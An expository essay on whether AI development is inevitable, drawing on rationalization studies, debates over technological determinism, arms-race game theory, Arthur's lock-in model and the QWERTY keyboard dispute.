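*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) later reported three field studies of opinion just before and just after a real change took effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes the first two. San Franciscans surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles were more favourable to it than those surveyed on the Tuesday before. In Ontario, smokers reported how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios before a ban on smoking there. Those asked again after the ban began remembered doing less of their smoking in those places than they had first reported. Smokers asked again just before the ban did not change their answers.

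In the third study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in early December 2016, in mid-January, and in the three days after Donald Trump's inauguration. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, people were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about him after the inauguration as to become more negative. Even people who disapproved of his performance that day showed this shift. It seemed to happen because his presidency now felt more real.

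These studies are more realistic than the speed-limit experiment, but Laurin couldn't randomly assign people to live under a ban or a president. The studies also measured opinion only briefly after each change. The size of the shift seems to depend on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while opinion moved less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage.

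### Testing inevitability for AI

If people react to AI as they do to speed limits, they should like it more when told it is certain and resist it when told it is likely but stoppable. This is an inference from research on other subjects, and a search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that varied whether AI was described as inevitable. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers three experiments with 7,867 Americans, but their messages were about bias in AI. Menon and Zhang, whose work appears in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, told people different things about when job-threatening AI would arrive. Those who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was far off. The experiment did not test the effect of saying that such AI might never arrive.

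The inference may also not hold. Laurin and colleagues suspected that some changes are too sudden or abhorrent to rationalise, such as a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages. Extinction surely belongs in that category. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, most Americans expected somebody to build superhuman AI, yet many still opposed it. Their opposition doesn't refute the theory, because they might have opposed it more strongly if they had thought it avoidable.

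In a direct test, researchers could give all participants the same short description of superhuman AI, including the same date of arrival. One group would read nothing about whether it could be prevented, a second would read that its development was certain whatever anyone did, and a third would read that it was very likely but that governments could still prevent it. Half of each group would also read about probable benefits and half about probable harms. The researchers would first check that participants believed what they had read, then ask how desirable they found the technology and offer them a real petition to sign. They would repeat the questions a month later. To detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, they would need about 256 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 1,500 in total.

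Kay and colleagues' theory predicts that both the "certain" and "very likely" groups would like the technology more than the group that read nothing about how likely it is. Laurin and colleagues' theory predicts that only the "certain" group would like it more, and that the "very likely" group would like it less. The petition would also reveal resignation, which neither theory requires. People who think nobody can stop AI have little reason to sign a petition against it, even if they dislike it as much as before.

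## Arguments over whether technology follows a fixed course

Senators and company leaders usually take only a sentence to claim that a technology's course is inevitable, and they illustrate it with a genie or a transistor. Scholars have argued about the question at much greater length since at least the 1920s, mostly using older examples such as mills, bicycles and power stations.

### Inventors who got there together

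Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. The jet engine would later have qualified, since Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each ran one in the spring of 1937. The argument from such cases has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Inventors who know nothing of each other often produce the same thing at about the same time.
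2. What these inventors share is the knowledge, tools and problems of their day.
3. Therefore those conditions produce the invention, and if one inventor had never been born, another would have made it.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers have turned their attention to the problem. The condition about attention weakens the conclusion considerably. Researchers tend to work on what somebody will pay for, so a society might delay a discovery by declining to fund it.

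Simultaneous discoveries also can't show that inventors find everything there is to find. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for an apple on a tree with a thousand apples. If they choose at random, about 264 apples will attract two or more people, the equivalent of a multiple discovery, while 368 will attract one person and 368 will stay on the tree.

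The real rate of overlap seems to be much lower than a quarter. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports the economist Matt Clancy's estimates of about 2–3% for simultaneous discovery and about 8% per decade for reinvention. At a constant 8% per decade, an idea that its discoverer kept secret would have an even chance of rediscovery after about 83 years. The wait would probably be shorter, because few people keep working on a problem after somebody has published the answer, which lowers the measured rate. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* also finds that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people already know to be big. Many people already consider powerful AI a big idea, so the higher rates are the relevant ones.

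Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's view on more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as multiple discoveries if the papers independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new papers instead of the old one. By this measure, breakthroughs emerge as multiple discoveries rather than single events. But two papers can displace the same earlier work without discovering the same thing, so the method may overcount multiple discoveries.

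### The order of techniques

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue", citing simultaneous invention as evidence. In his view, no society can reach the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before electricity.

Heilbroner argued that people can't build what they don't understand or what their industries can't make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting a piston to a cylinder in the eighteenth century. Heilbroner concluded that technology develops in a fixed order, because each stage supplies the knowledge and skill for the next. He admitted that he couldn't prove this, but he argued that technology rarely makes sudden leaps. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, for example. He also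 argued that many scientists would be willing to predict technology's general capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead.

His premises don't fully support his conclusion. Suppose people must grind lenses before they can make a telescope, and generate electricity before they can make an electric light. These four inventions could arrive in 24 orders, and the two requirements leave six, including one in which electric light comes before the lens. Requirements like these fix only part of the sequence and leave the rest to chance or choice.

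They also don't force anyone to take the next step. *Technological inevitability* (2008) cites the water mill, which the ancient world had but never fully developed. Heilbroner accepted this point and limited his sequence to societies that want to develop such technology.

Heilbroner was even more cautious about how machines affect society. A steam mill needs unskilled workers who keep fixed hours under a manager, so he thought technology largely determines who does the work and how they are supervised. But the Soviet Union ran similar machines under a different political system. He expected computers to bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", and said nobody could tell whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge.

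Society also affects which machines people use. Manufacturers in France and England tried interchangeable parts first, but the system took hold in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. MacKenzie cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand mills, because they could collect more dues from water mills. This is a problem for Marx's line that the hand mill gives you society with the feudal lord, which Heilbroner used as his starting point.

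Heilbroner concluded that determinism is a problem of a particular age, in which technical change has broken loose but the institutions for controlling it are still rudimentary. His account implies that technology would be less of an independent force if people built better institutions.

### Competition

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, proposed a theory of technological determinism based on competition between societies. Some technologies give their users a large advantage in war or trade. If even one group adopts such a technology, its rivals must copy it or lose resources to that group. So the technology spreads in the long run, even if most people would have preferred to live without it.

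Critics of determinism used to say that technology opens a door but forces nobody to walk through it. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His main example is Japan, whose rulers suppressed firearms for some two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853 with cannon that Japan could not match. Japan then industrialised within decades.

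Most historians and sociologists of technology had rejected determinism by the time Dafoe began his doctorate, and people in his department told him that nobody serious believed it. He noticed that scholars who study particular inventors and meetings tend to find choices, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that nobody chose. He argues that the first finding doesn't rule out the second, just as the fact that wind causes ripples on the sea doesn't rule out the moon causing tides.

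The theory has limits that matter for AI. Competition must be fierce enough that those who refuse a technology lose out, and Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in the modern era. Selection can also be slow, and a delay of two centuries matters to the people who live during it. Finally, the technology must help whoever uses it. An AI system that escaped human control would harm its builders along with their rivals, so selection would not favour building it. Countries might still build one if they wrongly expected it to give them an advantage.

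### The race as a game

The competition argument is often that each of two rivals will build powerful AI because the other will. Whether that follows depends on how much the rivals value each outcome. In the table, two countries each choose to build or hold off, and higher numbers are better for the country that receives them.

| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
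| Both hold off | 3 each | 4 each |
| One builds alone | 4 for the builder, 0 for the other | 3 for the builder, 0 for the other |
| Both build | 1 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if a country's rival holds off, the country gets 4 by building and 3 by holding off. If the rival builds, the country gets 1 by building and 0 by holding off. Building is better either way, so it follows that each country will build, even if both promise to hold off. Each then gets 1, though each could have had 3 if both had held off.

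The stag hunt takes its name from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, though either could catch a hare alone. In this game, a country does best by matching its rival, holding off if the rival holds off (4 against 3) and building if the rival builds (2 against 0). Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold off with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 4*p* from holding off and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from building, so holding off is better if *p* is above two-thirds. The countries therefore race only if they don't trust each other enough to hold off.

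Verification can turn the first game into the second. Suppose the countries in the prisoner's dilemma agree to hold off, and inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to build too. A country that cheats then expects a payoff of 1 × *q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 3*q*, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement if *q* is above one-third. The inspectors therefore don't need to catch every cheat, but the countries still need some trust. If *q* is one-half, a country does better to hold off only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same.

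More rivals make restraint harder. If four rivals decide independently and each is 90% likely to hold off, the chance that all four do is only about 66%. If one defector is enough to spoil the agreement, that is just short of the two-thirds needed in the stag hunt.

The game that describes AI depends partly on what people expect AI to do. If the winner of the race gets lasting military dominance, being the only one to build AI may be the best result, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the winner is likely to lose control of the machine, that result is much less attractive. The people who most fear extinction therefore have the weakest reason to consider the race unavoidable, unless they think their rivals don't share the fear. For this reason, persuading rivals, or at least finding out what they believe, is as useful as inspecting their data centres.

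### Everything possible, eventually

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for inevitability without assuming close rivals or a fixed order of inventions. His technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. He reasons that general progress improves instruments and understanding until even a neglected technology takes only a tiny effort to develop, so funding decisions can speed up or delay a capability but not prevent it.

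The conjecture is about capabilities, such as crossing an ocean by air, rather than particular machines, such as the airship. It gives no dates. Bostrom also says that people may obtain a capability and never use it, and that the results may depend on laws, individual choices and the order in which technologies arrive.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or people might never develop something they could have developed, even though research continued. If governments permanently banned superintelligence while medicine and physics flourished, the conjecture would be false in the second way. Bostrom's proviso therefore does not show that only an end to all research could prevent superintelligence, and using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail would assume the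 conclusion.

Bostrom's reason for the conjecture is still a serious problem for a ban. If computing keeps getting cheaper, more people will be able to break the ban, and enforcement that would work against a few companies might not work against millions of people. Enforcement would therefore have to keep getting stronger.

### Bicycles and bridges

Technology can also look inevitable because people remember only the design that won. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published a study of the early bicycle that became the standard case against determinism. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s partly because it was fast and dangerous. Many women and older men considered it unsafe, and makers tried a range of designs to suit them. The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, laughed at it until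 riders using it began to beat them.

Pinch and Bijker argue that the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle won because enough groups came to see it as the answer to their own problems, not because it was simply the best machine. A determinist might reply that it was the best machine for almost everyone, and that bicycles worldwide now look much like it. Both could be right. The bicycle's history is good evidence that users helped decide what counted as a good bicycle, but it gives little reason to think people might have ended up with no bicycle at all.

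The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that such choices can have lasting political effects. His best-known example is the planner Robert Moses, who allegedly built bridges on Long Island too low for buses, keeping people without cars, many of them Black, away from the beaches. Historians have since disputed that story, but Winner also compared energy sources. He argued that nuclear power needs central control and tight security, while communities can run solar power for themselves. If he is right, a society could be certain to generate more electricity and still have a choice about who controls it.

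### Young systems and old ones

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought that determinists and their critics were often describing the same systems at different stages. People can still shape a young system, but as it grows, it acquires what Hughes called technological momentum. Companies have invested in it, engineers have trained for it, and other industries have fitted their equipment to it. Dafoe gives American cities as an example, since a city that has spread out to suit cars is hard to make walkable.

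Momentum can produce lock-in, but it doesn't have to. Hughes described how Britain long kept local power plants, which suited its tradition of local government. According to Dafoe, the country gave them up for a national grid when keeping them became too costly. Dafoe also suspects that an early push would have changed the result less often than people claim, because the winning technology was usually cheaper or better.

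Acting early is hard even if young systems are the easiest to change, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city could easily have restricted cars, but few people could have foreseen motorway traffic jams.

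Collingridge proposed choosing technologies that are easy to correct instead of relying on foresight. A government might prefer many small power plants to one huge one, because it can close a small plant that turns out to be a mistake. This approach works only for mistakes that leave people able to correct them, so it offers little protection against extinction.

### The case that AI is inevitable

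The arguments for inevitability support different parts of the claim, which is easier to see when they are side by side.

| Argument | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous discovery | Discovery, once enough researchers are looking | Whether anyone turns the idea into a product |
| Fixed sequence | The order of some discoveries and developments | Whether a society takes the next step |
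| Competition | Development and adoption, if the advantage is large and rivals are close | Technologies that harm their users, and most social results |
| Completion conjecture | Discovery and development, at no particular date | Timing and use |

None of them does much for the outcome claim. Heilbroner comes closest, with his prediction about kinds of work.

The fullest recent argument that AI is inevitable comes from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor. Barnett and colleagues argue that societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, citing simultaneous discoveries and similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish after more than 10,000 years apart. They also argue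 that machines able to work without people will outcompete machines that only assist them. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no one there.

Their evidence on timing is good. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe adds that key ideas behind neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and that once it was, any doctoral student could have experimented with them. This makes it hard to believe that modern AI depended on one genius.

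The cleaning example supports a claim about adoption, but only for work where people want the result and don't care who does it. Parents who pay for a piano teacher may care a great deal about who teaches their child.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago answered Mechanize point by point. He observes that Mesoamericans knew about the wheel and put it on toys, but never used it for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago points out that people could have pushed carts themselves. This is a good counterexample to the idea that people adopt every useful invention they know about. It is weaker against Dafoe, who could reply that the choice lasted only until the Spanish arrived.

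Drago's better example is renewable energy. Barnett and colleagues say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could replace it, while nuclear weapons had no substitute and several countries built them. Drago replies that substitutes don't always exist beforehand, since governments and investors paid for wind and solar power for years before either could compete on cost. He hopes people will fund AI that assists workers in the same way, and thinks they should start while workers still have wages to spend on it. The example answers the claim that nobody can steer technology, but it is still unknown whether such AI could compete with full automation.

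Human cloning is harder for Mechanize to explain. Barnett and colleagues concede that it looks like a genuine exception, but say that cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Drago calls their position unfalsifiable, because they can always say afterwards that an abandoned technology was not decisive. His criticism is fair if they judge each case in hindsight. But their rule is that efforts to stop a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, and someone could test this by naming such technologies in advance and waiting to see whether any are stopped. Past cases of restraint can also count against the rule, if people at the time expected the advantage to be large.

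Other critics accept more of the Mechanize argument. *Human agency at stake* agrees that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit concedes that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but thinks it could get better at acting together, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its technologies. In the race game, this would mean better inspectors and more trust. Between January and September 2026, Amodei changed his mind about a slowdown, which suggests that such judgements can change quickly.

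### Inevitability as an excuse

Drago took the word "technocalvinism" from John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born whether to save or damn them. He objects on moral as well as historical grounds, because if the future is fixed, nobody is to blame for building it. He also points out that Mechanize was recruiting. Its essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable".

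jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, argues that AI companies need to sound inevitable to raise billions for a technology whose uses are still unclear, and quotes an older description of such talk as "convenient cover for tech companies". Dotson (2015) treats the antidemocratic slant of determinism as well established and extends the criticism of determinism to "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not have to ask before releasing something new. People who oppose the companies can also talk as if technology's course were inevitable. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* cites Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video in October 2025 called "AI could wipe out the working class".

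As with warnings of doom, having a motive for making the claim of inevitability doesn't make it false. Drago also argues that people who believed in inevitability would not bother to work for it, just as Marx would not have needed to write a pamphlet to bring on a revolution he considered certain. That argument goes too far, because a person can consistently believe an outcome is certain and still want to bring it about sooner.

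Dafoe answers the complaint that such talk robs citizens of their power to choose. He thinks people who want to change history need an accurate picture of where the system will resist them, or they will waste their effort. He suggests that researchers worried about safety may have sped up the arrival of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, which the market might otherwise have produced about two years later.

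Two years is a short time in the history of technology, but it could affect whether safety research can keep up. If people can change when full automation arrives, they are responsible for the timing they choose. Barnett and colleagues more or less accept this, since they write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. But then inevitability can't justify hastening it, so they have to rely on their separate argument that full automation will be good for people. Anyone who doubts that argument has a reason to prefer the delay.

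## Formal models of path dependence and of decisions that cannot be undone

Hughes and Collingridge thought that people can change a technology most easily while it is young. Economists have built small mathematical models that show why this might be so and how quickly the cost of a change can rise. Some of these models describe how a market can settle on one technology by accident. Others are about what to do when a decision is permanent and better information may come later.

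### Two technologies and a queue of buyers

The best-known model of lock-in is by W. Brian Arthur, an economist and engineer. He wrote the first version in 1983 at IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, and IIASA says it took six years and 14 rewrites to get the idea past orthodox economists. The journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), has been cited over 13,000 times, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

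In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must immediately choose A or B and keep it. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because engineers learn from experience and fix its faults. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

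Suppose people value their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| To someone who prefers A | 10 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |
| To someone who prefers B | 8 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |

At first everyone follows their own taste. But if A gets five adopters ahead, its lead is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is more than the 2 points by which some people prefer B. Those people now choose A as well. The lead grows to six, then seven, and nobody ever chooses B again. The same thing happens in reverse if B gets five ahead. (At a lead of exactly four, the two technologies are equally good for someone who prefers the one behind, and we can assume that such a person sticks with it.)

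Until one side leads by five, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, meaning that the walk stops for good when it reaches either one. Call the probability that A wins from a lead of *x* P(*x*). Since the next arrival moves the lead to *x* + 1 or *x* − 1 with equal probability, P(*x*) must be the average of P(*x* + 1) and P(*x* − 1). That makes P a straight line, which rises from 0 when A is five behind to 1 when A is five ahead:

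P(*x*) = (*x* + 5) ÷ 10

Each side therefore wins with probability one half from a tie, and A wins with probability 0.8 from a lead of 3. On average, one side locks in after 25 − *x*² further adoptions, which is 25 from a tie and 16 from a lead of 3.

An observer who knew everyone's tastes could confidently predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one, because that depends on which adopters happen to arrive early.

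### The price of changing course

When A leads by 20, its lead is worth 10 points. Someone who would prefer A even without that lead now values it 12 points above B, so a government that wanted everyone to choose B would have to start with a subsidy of more than 12 per adopter. The subsidy could fall by 0.5 with each person who took it, because A's lead would be shrinking. After 25 people had taken it, B would be five ahead and the government could end the subsidy. The subsidies would cost a little over 150 in total.

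If the government had acted when A's lead was only 5, it would have needed to pay ten people, at a total cost of a little over 22.5. Waiting until 15 more people have adopted A makes the change nearly seven times as expensive. This matches Collingridge's complaint about late action, but the model leaves out the other half of his dilemma, because the government in it already knows that it prefers B.

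When A leads by 20, a smaller steady subsidy of 5 for B changes nobody's choice. A steady subsidy of 10 wins over the people who naturally prefer B, because they value A only 8 points more, but not the people who naturally prefer A. Everyone then follows their own taste again and the race restarts. B takes over if A's lead falls to 15, and A wins for good if its lead reaches 25, so from a lead of 20 each has an even chance. Arthur warned that trying to keep both technologies alive in this way pushes policy "onto a razor-edge". He advised governments with a clear favourite to help it at the outset.

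### When accidents average out

These results depend on increasing returns. Under constant returns, where earlier adopters add nothing to a technology's value, people always follow their own taste and each technology's share approaches one half. Early luck matters less as adoptions accumulate. A's share will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 50% after 100 adoptions, and within half a point after 10,000.

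Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the best dam sites fill up. If each earlier adopter subtracted 0.5 instead of adding it, everyone would choose B whenever A got five ahead, and A whenever B did, so neither side's lead could exceed five and the market would again end up evenly split.

Increasing returns don't guarantee a monopoly either, because they may run out. If A and B each stopped improving after three adopters, neither could gain more than 1.5 points, which is too little to overcome a natural preference of 2, so both would survive. Anyone who argues that a real market will lock in therefore needs to show that the advantage of being ahead keeps growing for long enough.

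The Pólya urn shows that a process can be path-dependent without ending in monopoly. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. After three draws the urn contains five balls, and it is equally likely that one, two, three or four of them are red. If the draws continue indefinitely, the share of red balls settles at a value that could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws influence that value most.

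If the odds depend instead on the squares of the numbers of balls, one colour eventually fills nearly the whole urn. With two red balls and one blue, for example, red is four times as likely as blue, rather than twice. The economic historian Paul David used a generalised urn of this kind to explain how one keyboard layout could take over an industry.

### How a worse technology could win

In the example of A and B, neither technology is better overall, so nobody needs to regret the result. But Arthur's model can also produce a winner that is worse for everyone. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and A starts at 10 and gains 0.1 per adopter, while B starts at 8 and gains 0.5. The first person chooses A, which makes A slightly better, so everyone after them chooses it too. After 50 adoptions A is worth 15, but B would have been worth 33 if the same people had chosen it. Five early users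 would have made B the better choice for the sixth person, but nobody has a reason to go first. Because A wins every time, regardless of chance, this is lock-in without path dependence.

Arthur assumed that nobody owns either technology. This matters because an owner of B could offer the first person a discount of just over 2, the next person just over 1.5, and so on. The five discounts would total little more than 5, and the owner could recover the money from later customers. Inferior technologies should therefore win less often when an investor can see a better technology's potential and expects to profit from it.

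Arthur also assumed that people care only about past adopters. Buyers of a telephone or a word processor also care how many people will use it later, so their expectations matter. Suppose A and B are tied, and someone who prefers B expects the next 20 people all to choose A. If future adopters count as much as past ones, A is worth 8 + (20 × 0.5) = 18 to this person and B is worth 10, so the person chooses A even though it has no lead. David noted that a system could win simply because buyers expected it to. A company that persuades people its product is inevitable could make the prediction come true, at least for products whose value depends on other users.

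The model also leaves out the arrival of a third technology. If A has 100 adopters, it is worth 60 to someone who prefers it, so an incompatible newcomer would need to be worth more than 60 from its first day. A newcomer that worked with everything made for A would share A's advantage, so it would only need to be slightly better. This may be why personal computer users moved from Microsoft's DOS operating system to Windows more readily than to Apple's Macintosh, which required them to throw out a lot of equipment.

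### The QWERTY keyboard

Arthur's model shows that a market could lock in to an inferior technology, but not that any market has. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) supplied the most famous example, the standard English keyboard.

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In his machine, metal typebars swung up to strike the paper from below, and they jammed if the typist hit keys in quick succession. The typist couldn't see the damage without lifting the carriage. The keys started in alphabetical order, and Sholes spent years rearranging them to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics finished the layout. They moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman impress customers by quickly typing the brand name, TYPE WRITER, without leaving that row.

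QWERTY had only a small lead at first. David estimates that there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Inventors were already building typewriters without typebars, so they no longer had to arrange the keys to avoid jams. Some of these machines used a layout called "Ideal", whose home row contained ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly adopting QWERTY.

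David's explanation begins with touch typing, which typists developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. QWERTY machines and QWERTY typists therefore each became more useful as the other became more common. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. An employer also had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

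David concluded that competition had standardised the industry on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a rival layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. Dvorak typists held most of the world's speed records. David also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which reportedly found that a typist's extra speed on the Dvorak keyboard would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

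### The case against the QWERTY story

In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis called the usual story false in almost every important respect. Many scholars had cited the Navy study, but several major libraries couldn't find it, and Liebowitz and Margolis eventually got a copy from an organisation called Dvorak International.

The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28% from a starting speed of 29. But the report didn't explain how the Navy chose either group, and it measured the two groups' progress differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but compared the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four, which hid some of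 their early improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.

They also reported that the Navy's leading wartime expert on such studies was Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard. Earle Strong, a professor who tested keyboards for the American government, said that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

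Correcting for the averaging at the start would raise the QWERTY group's gain to roughly 50%, still less than the Dvorak group's 75%. The remaining gap isn't good evidence for Dvorak, because the two groups may have differed in ability, equipment or teaching. But the study's flaws don't show that the keyboards are equally good, either. Whether Dvorak is better remains an open question, and David needed to settle it in order to call QWERTY the wrong system.

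Neil Kay defends QWERTY on different grounds in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013). He found that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs and to the technical problems of their surroundings. This counts against the idea that the layout was an accident, but it is less relevant to whether the layout still suits people today, since phones don't have typebars that can jam.

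David's account of how QWERTY spread doesn't depend on the Navy study. Even if every keyboard had been equally fast, typists and employers would still have had good reasons to choose the same one, and a different keyboard might have won if it had been the early favourite. Much of the dispute is about whether the market made a mistake.

Arthur's other examples are just as hard to judge. He suggested that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars because of a small, temporary lead in the late 1890s, and cited engineering studies suggesting that a fully developed steam car could have been competitive. But engineers spent the next century improving petrol engines and largely neglected steam. If increasing returns are real, engineers don't develop a losing technology enough to learn how good it could become, so nobody can compare it fairly with the winner afterwards.

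### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, tried to clarify the debate by distinguishing three degrees of path dependence, based on whether the result is worse than it could have been and whether anyone could have known that when the choice was made.

| Degree | Is the result worse than an alternative? | Could people have done better with what they knew? | Example |
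|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | No | An island's drivers happen to settle on the left side of the road |
| Second | Yes, in hindsight | No | A town builds a bridge near its market, and years later most people move upstream |
| Third | Yes | Yes, at a reasonable cost | An office keeps a slow keyboard although everyone knows that a faster one would quickly repay the cost of retraining |

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common. They argue that only the third shows that markets fail, and that it should be rare because people who know about a cheap improvement usually make it. An encyclopaedia entry on FindLaw sets a similarly strict test for lock-in, requiring that better alternatives exist, that people know about them, and that switching would not cost much.

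This is why the Navy study mattered so much. If retraining really paid for itself in ten days, QWERTY was a third-degree case, and everyone was passing up a clear gain. Without that figure, QWERTY might be a first-degree case, or a second-degree one in which the better keyboard arrived after too many people had learned the old one.

Third-degree cases are possible even when everyone acts sensibly, because people may need to switch together. Suppose retraining costs each typist 5 and is worth 8 if all the others retrain too, but nothing if they don't. Everyone would gain 3 from a joint switch, but nobody has a reason to go first. This has the same structure as the stag hunt. A patent owner could try to organise the switch by paying for the first typists' training, much as the owner of technology B could offer discounts. How often third-degree cases occur depends largely on how often someone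 can do this.

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David replied that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than his critics presume. He also suggested that economists who resist the idea are themselves locked in, having invested too much in their existing methods to give them up. This doesn't answer their doubts about the keyboard, though it may be true of some of them.

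The three degrees classify outcomes by whether anyone made a mistake, not by how hard they are to undo. Switching sides of the road would be expensive for the island, even though neither side is better. The town with the bridge made no mistake given what was known at the time, but its residents still have a long drive. A society that adopts a new technology could easily end up like that town, because many of a technology's harms become clear only later.

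### The value of keeping a choice open

People who know they will learn more later have a reason to avoid decisions they can't undo. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the mathematics of this in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered land that developers could build on at any time but could never return to wilderness. They showed that irreversible development should face a higher standard even if the decision-maker cares only about average results. Building on the land destroys its option value, which is the value of being able to decide after learning more.

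In a simple two-period example, a new technology brings a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second, it has a 70% chance of bringing another gain of 10 and a 30% chance of bringing a loss of 40. People find out which it will be before the second period begins.

| Decision | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 10 + (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 40) | 5 |
| Wait, then adopt only if it is safe | 0 + (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) | 7 |
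| Adopt now, and withdraw if it is harmful | 10 + (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) | 17 |

Waiting is better than adopting the technology now, even though the first line shows a positive number for adoption. Waiting gives up a guaranteed gain of 10 but avoids the loss. The best choice is to adopt a technology that people can withdraw. Making the technology reversible is worthwhile if doing so reduces the payoff by less than 10.

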